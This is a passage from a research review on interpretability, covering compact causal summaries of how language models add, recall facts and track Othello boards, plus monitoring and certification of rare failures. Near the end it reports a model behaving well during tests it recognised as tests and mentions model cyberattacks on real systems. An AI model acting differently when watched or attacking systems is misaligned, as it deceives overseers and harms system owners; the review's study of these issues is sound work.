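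A compact proof also gives no information about a model's mistakes if it bounds task accuracy, as it did in this study. The method allows other scores, so one could try to bound the model's agreement with a summary instead. For sums of two numbers below 100, the model can be run on all 10,000 problems, so a proof would be useful mainly for grading the explanation. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and cites two later papers that develop it.

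### How certain is an intervention score?

Most intervention scores come from a sample of swaps, so they have a margin of error, which papers often leave out. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, treats a score such as IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps. If the experimenter fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, then with 95% confidence the true average is within

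$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 1,000 swaps, about the size of the benchmark's test set for addition, the margin is 4.3 points. The best-layer scores of 64% and 65% for the carry in Llama are therefore indistinguishable. They are also the best of 64 candidates (32 layers and two positions), and correcting for this choice widens the margin to 6.3 points.

Researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes this formula invalid. Asiaee's alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however often the experimenter looks. After 5,000 swaps, the simplest version has a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for the fixed plan. Another version narrows faster when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds. For a compressed image classifier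 with a measured score of 98.4%, it needed 342 tests instead of 9,849 to certify a score of at least 95%. It would help much less with a score of 65%, because the results then vary almost as much as possible.

The experimenter can also concentrate tests on suspected failures, such as sums whose tens digits add up to 9, and then reweight the results to estimate the average over the original population. In Asiaee's tests, this worked better for finding failures than for certifying high scores. In one case it raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

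These bounds don't cover the choice of population or the meaning of the score. If the benchmark consisted entirely of carry-only pairs, a patch that copies the whole answer could score close to 100%. With enough swaps, the interval around that score would be very narrow, but the score still wouldn't be evidence that the model has a carry.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to report all four measures for one summary of addition in one model. The carry summary has intervention scores in Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, but only for problems the models get right. The lookahead rule has detailed error results for three models, and results from one kind of intervention for one of them. The magnitude-and-last-digit rule fits the size of many errors, but nobody has published an IIA for it.

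The missing measurement looks feasible for Llama-3.1-8B and sums of two numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model gets 98% of these 10,000 problems right, which leaves about 200 errors. One could run every problem and calculate task accuracy, output agreement and error prediction exactly. A calculator would already agree with the model on 98% of the problems, so the interesting result is the probability that the summary assigns to the 200 wrong answers. Swaps would have to be sampled, with a stated margin of error, because there are 100 million ordered pairs of problems. The sample should include problems that the model gets wrong, because the summary can predict a swap's effect on those only if it specifies which intermediate value was mistaken. If a summary makes no claim about some inputs, its coverage would also need to be reported.

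## Which ensembles have a short summary and which do not?

An ensemble has a short summary when each of its heuristics captures part of one regular function, and has none when the task itself is irregular. A neuron that fires for sums between 150 and 180 and a neuron that fires for sums ending in 8 both depend on the sum, so anyone who knows the sum can predict both. Neurons that help a model recall which sport each athlete plays may not depend on any shared quantity. One of them might fire for LeBron James, Tom Brady and forty other people with nothing relevant in common, and the only way to describe it would be to list them.

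### Rules and tables

Description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something, makes the contrast precise. Suppose someone assigns one of three sports to each of 1,500 athletes at random. There are $3^{1500}$ possible assignments, so picking out one of them takes

$$1500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}377 \text{ bits}.$$

Whatever the encoding, fewer than one assignment in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than this, because there are too few short bit strings. The same limit applies to a table on paper and to the weights of a network.

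A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 199 possible answers and takes about 76,000 bits if we treat the entries as unrelated. The rule "add the two numbers" replaces the whole table, and it also works for numbers outside the table. The athletes' table is much smaller, at only 300 bytes, but it grows by 1.6 bits with every new athlete and gives no information about athletes who aren't in it.

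A regular task doesn't guarantee a short summary, because the summary has to describe the network, including its mistakes. Llama3.1-8B gets about 200 of those 10,000 sums wrong. If its errors followed no pattern, just identifying those sums would take about 1,400 bits, more than half the length of the athletes' table.

A summary with few variables can still be long. "Look up the athlete's sport, then name it" has one intermediate variable and might pass every interchange intervention, but the rule that computes the variable would be a table of 2,400 bits.

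### Facts as sums of votes

Language models recall facts partly by adding up separate contributions to the answer, much as they do in arithmetic. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied this mainly in Pythia-2.8b, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompts covered ten relations, including capital cities, sports and universities. They kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and it usually came first.

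They measured how much each component's output directly raises the logit of each possible answer. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split its contribution by source token. They called a head a subject head if it raised the right answer's logit more than ten times as much through the subject ("The Colosseum") as through the relation ("is in the country of"), and a relation head if the ratio was reversed. They found four mechanisms at the final token.

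| Mechanism | What it raises for the Colosseum prompt |
|---|---|
| Subject heads | Things associated with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | Many countries, whatever the subject is |
| Mixed heads | Many countries, and Italy more than the others |
| MLP blocks | Many countries, with no preference for Italy |

Italy ranks first because both the subject and the relation support it. Albania, in second place, and Rome, in third, show traces of these two kinds of support. Some subject heads also boost "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

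Most of this evidence concerns direct contributions to the logits, which don't show what would happen if a mechanism were missing. In the one causal check, patching the top few relation heads did not lower performance on average, which suggests that their output doesn't depend on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues did not try to measure how important each mechanism is, and they admit that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary.

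A classifier for multiples of 6 illustrates the general idea. One circuit adds 1 to the score of even numbers, another adds 1 to the score of multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5 from every score. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

Part of factual recall can be summarized by a short rule, "choose the answer that fits both the subject and the relation." This resembles adding by choosing the number that fits both a rough size and a last digit. But while the model can work out the last digit of a sum it has never seen, it has to memorize that the Colosseum is in Italy, so a summary of recall also needs a long table of facts.

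### The athletes' table

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda tried to find out how a model stores such a table. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup down to five early MLP blocks with about 50,000 neurons. The input to these blocks is a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname, and a linear classifier can recover the sport from the output. This reduced model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

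This summarises well where the lookup happens and what goes in and out, but the team could not summarise what happens in between. Other attributes can be harder to isolate, as the attempt to find a subspace for a city's language showed.

The blocks have to detect combinations of names, for the same reason that Claude 3.5 Haiku needs lookup-table features for combinations of numbers. A linear lookup can't support basketball for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without giving the same total support to the invented Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The simplest proposal was that individual neurons each detect a set of full names and directly write out everything the model knows about those people. Three results contradicted it:

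- Cutting the connections between the five blocks damaged performance, so later blocks build on earlier ones.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
- The neurons that write the answer did only about 23% of the combining themselves (the median figure). Earlier neurons had done the rest.

The team also considered a "hash and lookup" scheme, in which early blocks scramble each name into a unique code and later blocks look up the code. If the scrambling were pure, a classifier would identify the sport only at chance (33%) until the lookup began. But its accuracy was already 50% on the summed name vectors, and it rose fairly smoothly from block to block. The early blocks did break up the linear structure of names, so a looser version of the scheme may be partly right, though the team found that version very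 hard to falsify.

One neuron did have an obvious label. In 89% of pairs of a baseball player and another athlete, it is more active for the baseball player, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it partly amplifies a result that earlier neurons have already computed, and it also fires on "External" in the heading "External Links".

In a later post of the series, Google DeepMind's team argued that they should have expected this. In pure memorisation, no property shared by many examples helps with the answer. For example, several athletes may have the first name George, but that doesn't determine their sport. A neuron that contributes to the lookup can therefore only represent an arbitrary mixture, such as 3 × "is LeBron James" + 1 × "is Aaron Judge". One could also describe an addition neuron by listing its activation for every problem, but that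 neuron has a much shorter description.

The argument is convincing about length but less so about legibility. A description of a network with one neuron per athlete would be as long as the table, but anyone could read it. There are more than enough neurons, at 50,000, to store 1,500 athletes this way, so something else must explain why Pythia doesn't.

Real names aren't assigned at random either. The team call the intermediate case "memorisation with rules of thumb" and give the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorise exceptions like "children". For athletes, rules of thumb save very little. Suppose a rule based on the separate names is right half the time, like the classifier above. Recording whether the rule is right for a given athlete takes one bit, and when it is wrong, choosing between the two remaining sports takes another. The average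 is 1.5 bits per athlete instead of 1.58, which saves about 130 of the 2,400 bits, even without counting the bits needed to describe the rule.

Correlations between facts can save more space. If a model already stores every athlete's team, it needs only a table of about 90 teams to get each athlete's sport, but it still has to store which team each athlete plays for.

### Newer work on fact storage

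Research from 2025 and 2026 helps explain why the table is so hard to read. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, a network that can store any assignment of $V$ possible answers to $K$ names needs at least on the order of $K \log V$ parameters. They also report that language models store facts at this optimal rate and that schemes that store facts in individual neurons do not. A neuron in Pythia 2.8B has about 5,000 weights, which is a lot to use for one athlete.

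They then built MLP blocks that store facts efficiently. Write $\mathbf{k}_i$ for the vector of name $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ for the vector of its answer. The block's output for a query $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$\sum_i \mathbf{v}_i\, K(\mathbf{k}_i, \mathbf{z}),$$

where $K$ measures how similar the query is to each stored name. When the query is one of the stored names, that name's term supplies the right answer and all the other terms add interference. With $F$ facts, $m$ neurons and vectors of length $d$ pointing in random directions, the interference grows roughly as $\sqrt{F \log F/(md)}$, so the right answer wins as long as there are enough neurons. Every neuron writes a mixture of all the answers, and none has a meaningful label.

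The block can still be described briefly by the formula plus the list of facts. So we may be able to summarise how a model stores its facts, though not which facts it stores. This is evidence only of what an MLP can do, and Pythia may work differently. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be rewritten in a similar form, but this applies equally to MLPs that add and MLPs that memorise. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) argues that building a network with a known mechanism can reveal principles that are hard to extract from learned weights.

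Accounts of trained models haven't advanced as far. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still describes recall in two steps, where MLP layers first combine features such as those for "Michael" and "Jordan" and then retrieve associated facts from the weights. Its worked example is idealised.

Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* suggests a possible way to tell in advance which parts of a network are lookup tables. Changing the weights behind a shared computation affects the model's loss on many examples, while changing the weights that hold a memorised item affects it on very few, so the average loss curves less sharply in the memorised item's directions. But a neuron for results between 150 and 180 also matters for few examples. Low curvature can therefore show that a component is narrow, but not whether a short rule connects it to thousands of others.

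### A clean board from messy rules

A network trained on Othello games shows that an ensemble can have a short summary even when its individual rules look disorganized. Players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change sides. OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from move lists from random games, without being given the rules or shown a board.

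*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the board. From the end of layer 4 onward, linear classifiers can classify each square as empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent with over 99% accuracy. Changing the activations along the directions these classifiers use changes which moves the network predicts. "Work out the board, then find the legal moves" is therefore a short summary with causal support.

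The network seems to compute the board state with many local rules. In 2024, researchers found a neuron that fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and that then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and it doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it.

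Later neurons recognise patterns that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and the researchers found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Unlike the list of athletes, this long list can be generated from one sentence: a pattern starts from any square and runs in any of the eight directions over one or more opposing discs to one of your own. The 1,036 consist of 4 × 168 patterns along rows and columns and 4 × 91 along diagonals. They include 76 for the four central squares, where nobody can ever move because discs stand there from the start.

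Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting each neuron with a decision tree that applies at most four tests to the game. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the activations of well-fitted neurons with the trees' outputs, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they used those neurons' average activations instead.

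They also removed only the neurons that detect one pattern for one square. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of moving to that square to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The trees evidently identify the right neurons. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising that it is legal.

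In OthelloGPT, the state of a square is the sum of what many neurons write along the same directions, and a sum can be far more reliable than its parts. If nine independent rules are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. OthelloGPT's rules are neither independent nor equally weighted, but the same effect could make its board representation accurate even though many of the rules are not.

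Later layers depend on the total, whichever rules produced it, so intervening on the board state tests how the network uses the board but not how it computes it. "Work out the board" can be a faithful summary from layer 5 onward, even though the earlier layers don't follow the schoolbook procedure of updating the board after every move.

That procedure is short for a person but probably doesn't fit in the network. OthelloGPT has eight layers and has mostly computed the board state by around layer 5. When it processes the next move, its early layers can use only what the early layers computed for previous moves, so they can't start from the finished board. The network has to reconstruct the position from the list of moves in a few steps, which suits a collection of parallel local rules.

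### Recovering the variables without a guess

Someone had to think of the board before anyone could test for it. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) prove that one can instead recover a summary from the network's own variables under certain conditions, mainly that many variables influence one another only through a few factors.

Write $A_{ij} = 1$ if neuron $i$ directly influences neuron $j$, and 0 otherwise. The causal graph has low rank if a small number of factors accounts for all these influences:

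$$A_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{exactly when, for some factor } k, \quad Q_{ik} = 1 \text{ and } R_{jk} = 1.$$

$Q$ records which neurons feed each factor, and $R$ records which neurons each factor affects. If 1,000 neurons influence 1,000 later ones, there can be a million arrows between them. If all the influence passes through two factors, 4,000 arrows are enough.

We can then remove the neurons and keep a causal model with only the factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that this smaller model is a causal abstraction of the original. Fixing one neuron in the original usually corresponds to changing the rule that sets the value of the factor it feeds, not to fixing that value.

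Finding the factors from data requires further assumptions. Each factor must have "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor affects. There must be no hidden common causes and no influences that cancel out exactly. The split into factors is then unique, apart from their order. Their values are still ambiguous. Unless a factor's rules are linear, any one-to-one recoding of its values fits the data equally well. The method also requires the number of factors in advance, and a person still has to recognise what each factor means.

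On artificial graphs with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the factors the method found had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least some of the rules were linear. The study included only five neural networks, all small, with 96 hidden neurons each, trained to recognise multiples of 6. One recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. Divisibility by 3 was much less clear, scoring 0.32 on a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. Irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. Saulus and colleagues suggest that a network might use another strategy, perhaps a heuristic that works only for numbers up to a million, the range it was trained on. They leave it to future work to test whether changing the factors reliably changes a network's answers.

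Language models are not known to satisfy these assumptions, and the study doesn't test any. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write to six circles look like a step of low rank, and a neuron that writes to only one circle would be a natural anchor. But the theorem also requires later neurons that depend on only one circle, and the residual stream carries much other information past this step.

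Low rank does not guarantee a short summary either, because it limits the number of factors but not how much information each can hold. In a network where every neuron in one layer influences every neuron in the next, $A$ contains only ones between those layers and has rank 1. A single factor that copies the whole layer would then satisfy the definition without summarising anything. Even a factor that holds little information can have a long rule. For example, an athlete's name might influence the answer only through one factor with three values, but computing that factor would still require the whole table.

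## Should interpretability research aim for compact summaries?

Compact summaries are a sensible goal for anyone who wants to understand a model's usual behaviour or guess where it will make mistakes, but they are a weak basis for promising that a rare failure will never happen. Much of the disagreement about them comes from people having different uses in mind.

The simplest argument in favour is that people can use a compact summary to reason about a model. Someone who knows that a model looks only one column ahead when it adds can tell that 246 + 155 is risky for it and 252 + 163 is safe. Nobody could work this out from a list of 3,200 neurons without a computer. But a summary that is easy to reason with may still mislead on inputs unlike the ones researchers used to find it.

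### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a summary's variables help predict if a model will answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. They took summaries that earlier researchers had proposed for five tasks and used DAS to locate the variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task asks whether an item costs between two given prices. In the summary for this task, the model compares the item's price with each limit and answers yes if it passes both comparisons.

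Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the part of the model's state that holds a variable on a new prompt and copies it into several prompts that the model has already solved. In the task with two names, for example, if the model answers the new prompt with the first-named person, the copied state should make it choose the first-named person in the other prompts too. The method predicts that the answer to the new prompt is right if the model does this consistently, and wrong if its answers vary.

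Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that need no summary. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a linear probe, trained on right and wrong answers, that reads the model's whole state at the last token of the prompt. They then changed prompt details that shouldn't matter, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The table gives one such change for each task. Each score is the probability that a method rates a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Where a method has several variants, the table shows the best score.

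| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a range, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Two names, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, new worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

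Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, though its lead in the last row is within the noise. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts, and the model's confidence did slightly better on exam questions. The probe scored 0.955 on prices in dollars but 0.627 when the currency changed, which shows how misleading results on familiar prompts can be.

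Most of the gain came from running the swaps rather than from knowing where the variables are. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the variables instead of the last token, it scored 0.693 with the new currency, only a little better than before. The swaps made this difference only when the researchers specified how to read the answer out of the model's text. A version that instead compared the first few tokens scored 0.624.

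Locations in the network with a higher IIA generally predicted mistakes better, but this pattern didn't hold when IIA was close to 100%. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. A summary can therefore accurately describe a step that has little to do with the model's errors.

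This is still the best evidence that summaries have practical uses. A summary can be useful even if it is incomplete. For the exam questions, the summary covered only the multiple-choice format, not law or algebra. But none of the five tasks was addition, and the method predicts whether the model's answer will be wrong but not which wrong answer it will give.

### When does a computation explain anything?

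Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue for the same approach on philosophical grounds. In their view, explaining a behaviour means finding what makes a difference to it, so that we can say what would have happened under other conditions. A computational explanation does this by claiming that a system carries out some algorithm. They argue that causal abstraction defines what this claim means. On this view, "the model adds by combining a rough size with a last digit" is a claim about what would happen after a swap, and it is false if the swap has a different result.

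They don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. One of their examples is a circuit for the equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. The circuit computes whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but it never separately checks the second pair. Comparing the two computed values still reveals whether the second pair matches. So if the alignment can transform the circuit's state freely enough, the circuit implements a summary that checks each pair in turn. Sutter and colleagues show that this problem is general.

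Geiger and colleagues keep the loose definition of implementation but say an explanation should also be compact and predict what happens in new situations. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, apparently by checking each pair. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm predicts success when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the variable we called "same" was at best "same face". Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of test for addition by patching between calendar questions and plain sums, and the sum variable in Llama-3.1-8B mostly passed.

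They also suggest why a simpler summary may be better than a more accurate one. A network might follow the carry summary on every problem except one, where it drops the carry. A longer summary could list the exception and match the network perfectly, but by that summary the dropped carry would not be a mistake. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler summary, even though it predicts the wrong output for this problem.

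I see no gap in that argument, but it supports looking for short summaries more than it supports any particular summary.

Geiger and colleagues add that good learners, human or artificial, tend to find compact solutions, which would make short summaries more likely to be true. Heuristic ensembles are a reason for caution about this claim. Llama3-8B learned thousands of narrow detectors for addition, even though addition has a one-line rule.

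### One summary, two uses

The most serious objection is that a summary can be right on average but wrong on the few inputs that matter most for safety. Suppose a summary of how a model does addition predicts the model's answer on 95% of inputs, and does equally well after swaps. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to explain the model's typical behaviour, but not for one who wants to rule out answers that are off by 100, because the summary predicts that such answers never occur when they actually occur once in 10,000 inputs.

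| Out of a million inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| The summary predicts the model's answer | 950,000 |
| The summary predicts a different answer | 50,000 |
| The model's answer is off by 100 | 100 |

The summary is very useful to the first engineer. It gives the right account of a randomly chosen problem 19 times out of 20, and a wrong account wastes some time.

The summary is nearly useless to the second engineer. All 100 failures are among the 50,000 inputs it gets wrong, where they make up one case in 500. Agreement of 95% would also be compatible with no failures, or with 50,000. Agreement alone could show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 only if the summary matched the model on more than 99.99% of inputs.

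Showing 99.99% agreement by sampling, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 tests without a mismatch, because $(1 - 0.0001)^{30000} \approx 0.05$. But if the engineer ran the model on 30,000 problems and never saw an answer off by 100, that would give the same assurance without a summary. In either case, the assurance covers only inputs like those in the sample.

Averages can hide gaps in other kinds of description too. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features and still raise the model's prediction loss by just a small fraction of a unit.

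The best reply is that rare failures are a problem for every incomplete description, including a list of neurons with approximate labels. A summary can at least suggest where to look. The lookahead rule, for example, narrows the search for first-digit errors to about a tenth of problems. This works for failures the summary predicts, but the second engineer is worried about one it doesn't predict.

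### Finding only what one looks for

Another objection is that researchers find the kinds of mechanism they have already thought of. Nikankin and colleagues chose their five types of heuristic by looking at plots, and they acknowledge this limit. Huang and colleagues' method also requires someone to propose a summary in advance. A network might use a quantity that nobody has named, and searching for the carry would not reveal it.

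Interventions offer some protection because they can show that a summary is wrong even when the researchers who proposed it expected it to pass. Researchers looked for the carry because schoolchildren use one, but it scored poorly in Llama and Gemma. Failures can also reveal a missing variable, as happened when researchers bucketed the inputs of a logic task. The objection applies at least as strongly to neuron labels, since those also come from people, and Nikankin and colleagues did not test their categories as strictly as a swap that must produce a stated answer would.

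Interventions can't rule out a better summary that nobody has proposed, and several summaries may pass the same tests on one network. Huang and colleagues hope that automated tools will propose candidates. A tool could describe a subspace in words, and an experimenter could turn the description into a causal model and test it with swaps. This would widen the search, but a tool trained on human descriptions may miss some of the same summaries that people do.

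### Are the heuristics the right level?

Under the strong form of the heuristics hypothesis, a network's computation consists of simple local functions, such as "if the input mentions Michael Jordan, write 'basketball player'", and researchers should study these functions rather than look for summaries of them. Planning or a model of the world would then be a name for many heuristics working together. A full account of one run might need between a thousand and a million of them.

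Several recent studies make this more attractive by arguing that neurons are easier to read than researchers had assumed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that they can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly.

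In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also on a prompt with little else in common, about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This weakens the earlier conclusion that the storage of facts is unreadable, although a readable table would still have to be long enough to list every fact.

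One can break any computation into heuristics if there is no limit on their number, so the hypothesis fits every possible finding unless it also claims that people can understand the pieces and how they combine. The neuron studies give better evidence that people can understand the pieces than that they can understand how the pieces combine. For example, someone who knows that a neuron promotes results from 150 to 180 can't predict from that alone whether the model will answer 158.

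A compact summary is also compatible with an account of the local rules. In OthelloGPT, "work out the board, then find the legal moves" describes the later layers well, and it is the better tool for determining which moves the network will treat as legal. The local rules are needed to explain why the network sometimes gets a square wrong.

AI agents change this argument somewhat. They can already read and test thousands of neurons, so it matters less that a person can't. But someone who asks an agent why the model failed will want an answer in a few sentences. That answer is a summary, and it needs the same tests as one a person wrote.

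### Judging a summary by a stated use

A middle position is that researchers should state what a summary is for and how much error that use can tolerate. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, after their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had measured progress by how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but came to doubt that this measure meant much. They ask "What error do we need" and what a given error would allow anyone to do. The same questions apply to a summary with an IIA of 65%.

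They now recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tests where success would be evidence of progress toward the final goal. For instance, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Huang and colleagues had a similar hope for causal variables and got a better result, perhaps partly because they chose their variables by intervention.

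An error of 5% is usually tolerable for debugging, as it was for the first engineer, but monitoring is harder. In the example above, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the model departed from the summary would raise 50,000 alarms per million inputs, of which 100 would be genuine. People couldn't check that many, but a second automatic test perhaps could. Monitoring this way makes sense only for tasks where nobody can easily compute the right answer. For addition, a calculator would be a much better monitor. This summary can't be used to certify that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000.

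Shone and Dunlap (2026) apply this standard to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Comparing neurons directly with short summaries on tasks like these would settle more than further argument about the right level of description.

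Critics worry that this standard favours work that beats a metric, whether or not it produces understanding. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, this happens because interpretability methods take more resources than black-box methods and have to beat them on the same metric. The risk is real. For example, a narrow metric would have favoured the probe that did so well on prices in dollars. Testing on changed inputs reduces the risk, because a method that has only picked up a quirk of the familiar prompts tends to fail on them.

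Another middle position is to keep the summary and add a description of where it is wrong. Suppose a simple rule marks the 5% of inputs on which the summary in the example is wrong. The failures are then 1 in 500 among the marked inputs, so about 1,500 tests there would give a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 30,000 tests on random inputs.

The map is much less useful for ruling out failures, because that also requires checking that the unmarked inputs are free of them. Doing this by sampling would take about 28,500 more tests. A compact proof could in principle replace the sampling, but so far such proofs work only for very small networks.

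### What research groups now aim for

The large groups have moved away from trying to understand models completely, but they haven't made compact causal summaries their new goal. Nanda and colleagues say their team pivoted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that matter for safety. They credit the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding" and consider near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, though they don't argue that everyone should stop trying. Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

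Their main example shows that even a little understanding can be useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This can be read as a summary with a single variable, "this is a test", that affects how the model behaves. The summary explains almost nothing about how the model decides what to do, but it partly corrected a seriously misleading result. Because the correction was only partial, 8% isn't a reliable estimate of the true rate.

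*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many groups, presents understanding a network's mechanisms as a means to concrete scientific and engineering goals. This fits with judging a summary by its use, but doesn't favour short descriptions over long ones.

Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward describing model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". These priorities are compatible with compact summaries but don't commit the team to producing them.

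One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than its predecessors. Their written reasoning then reveals less, so descriptions of the internal computation become more valuable. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate particular incidents, such as cyberattacks by its models on real systems, and often wants to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A summary of typical behaviour can help with this only if the model's usual mechanism caused the incident.
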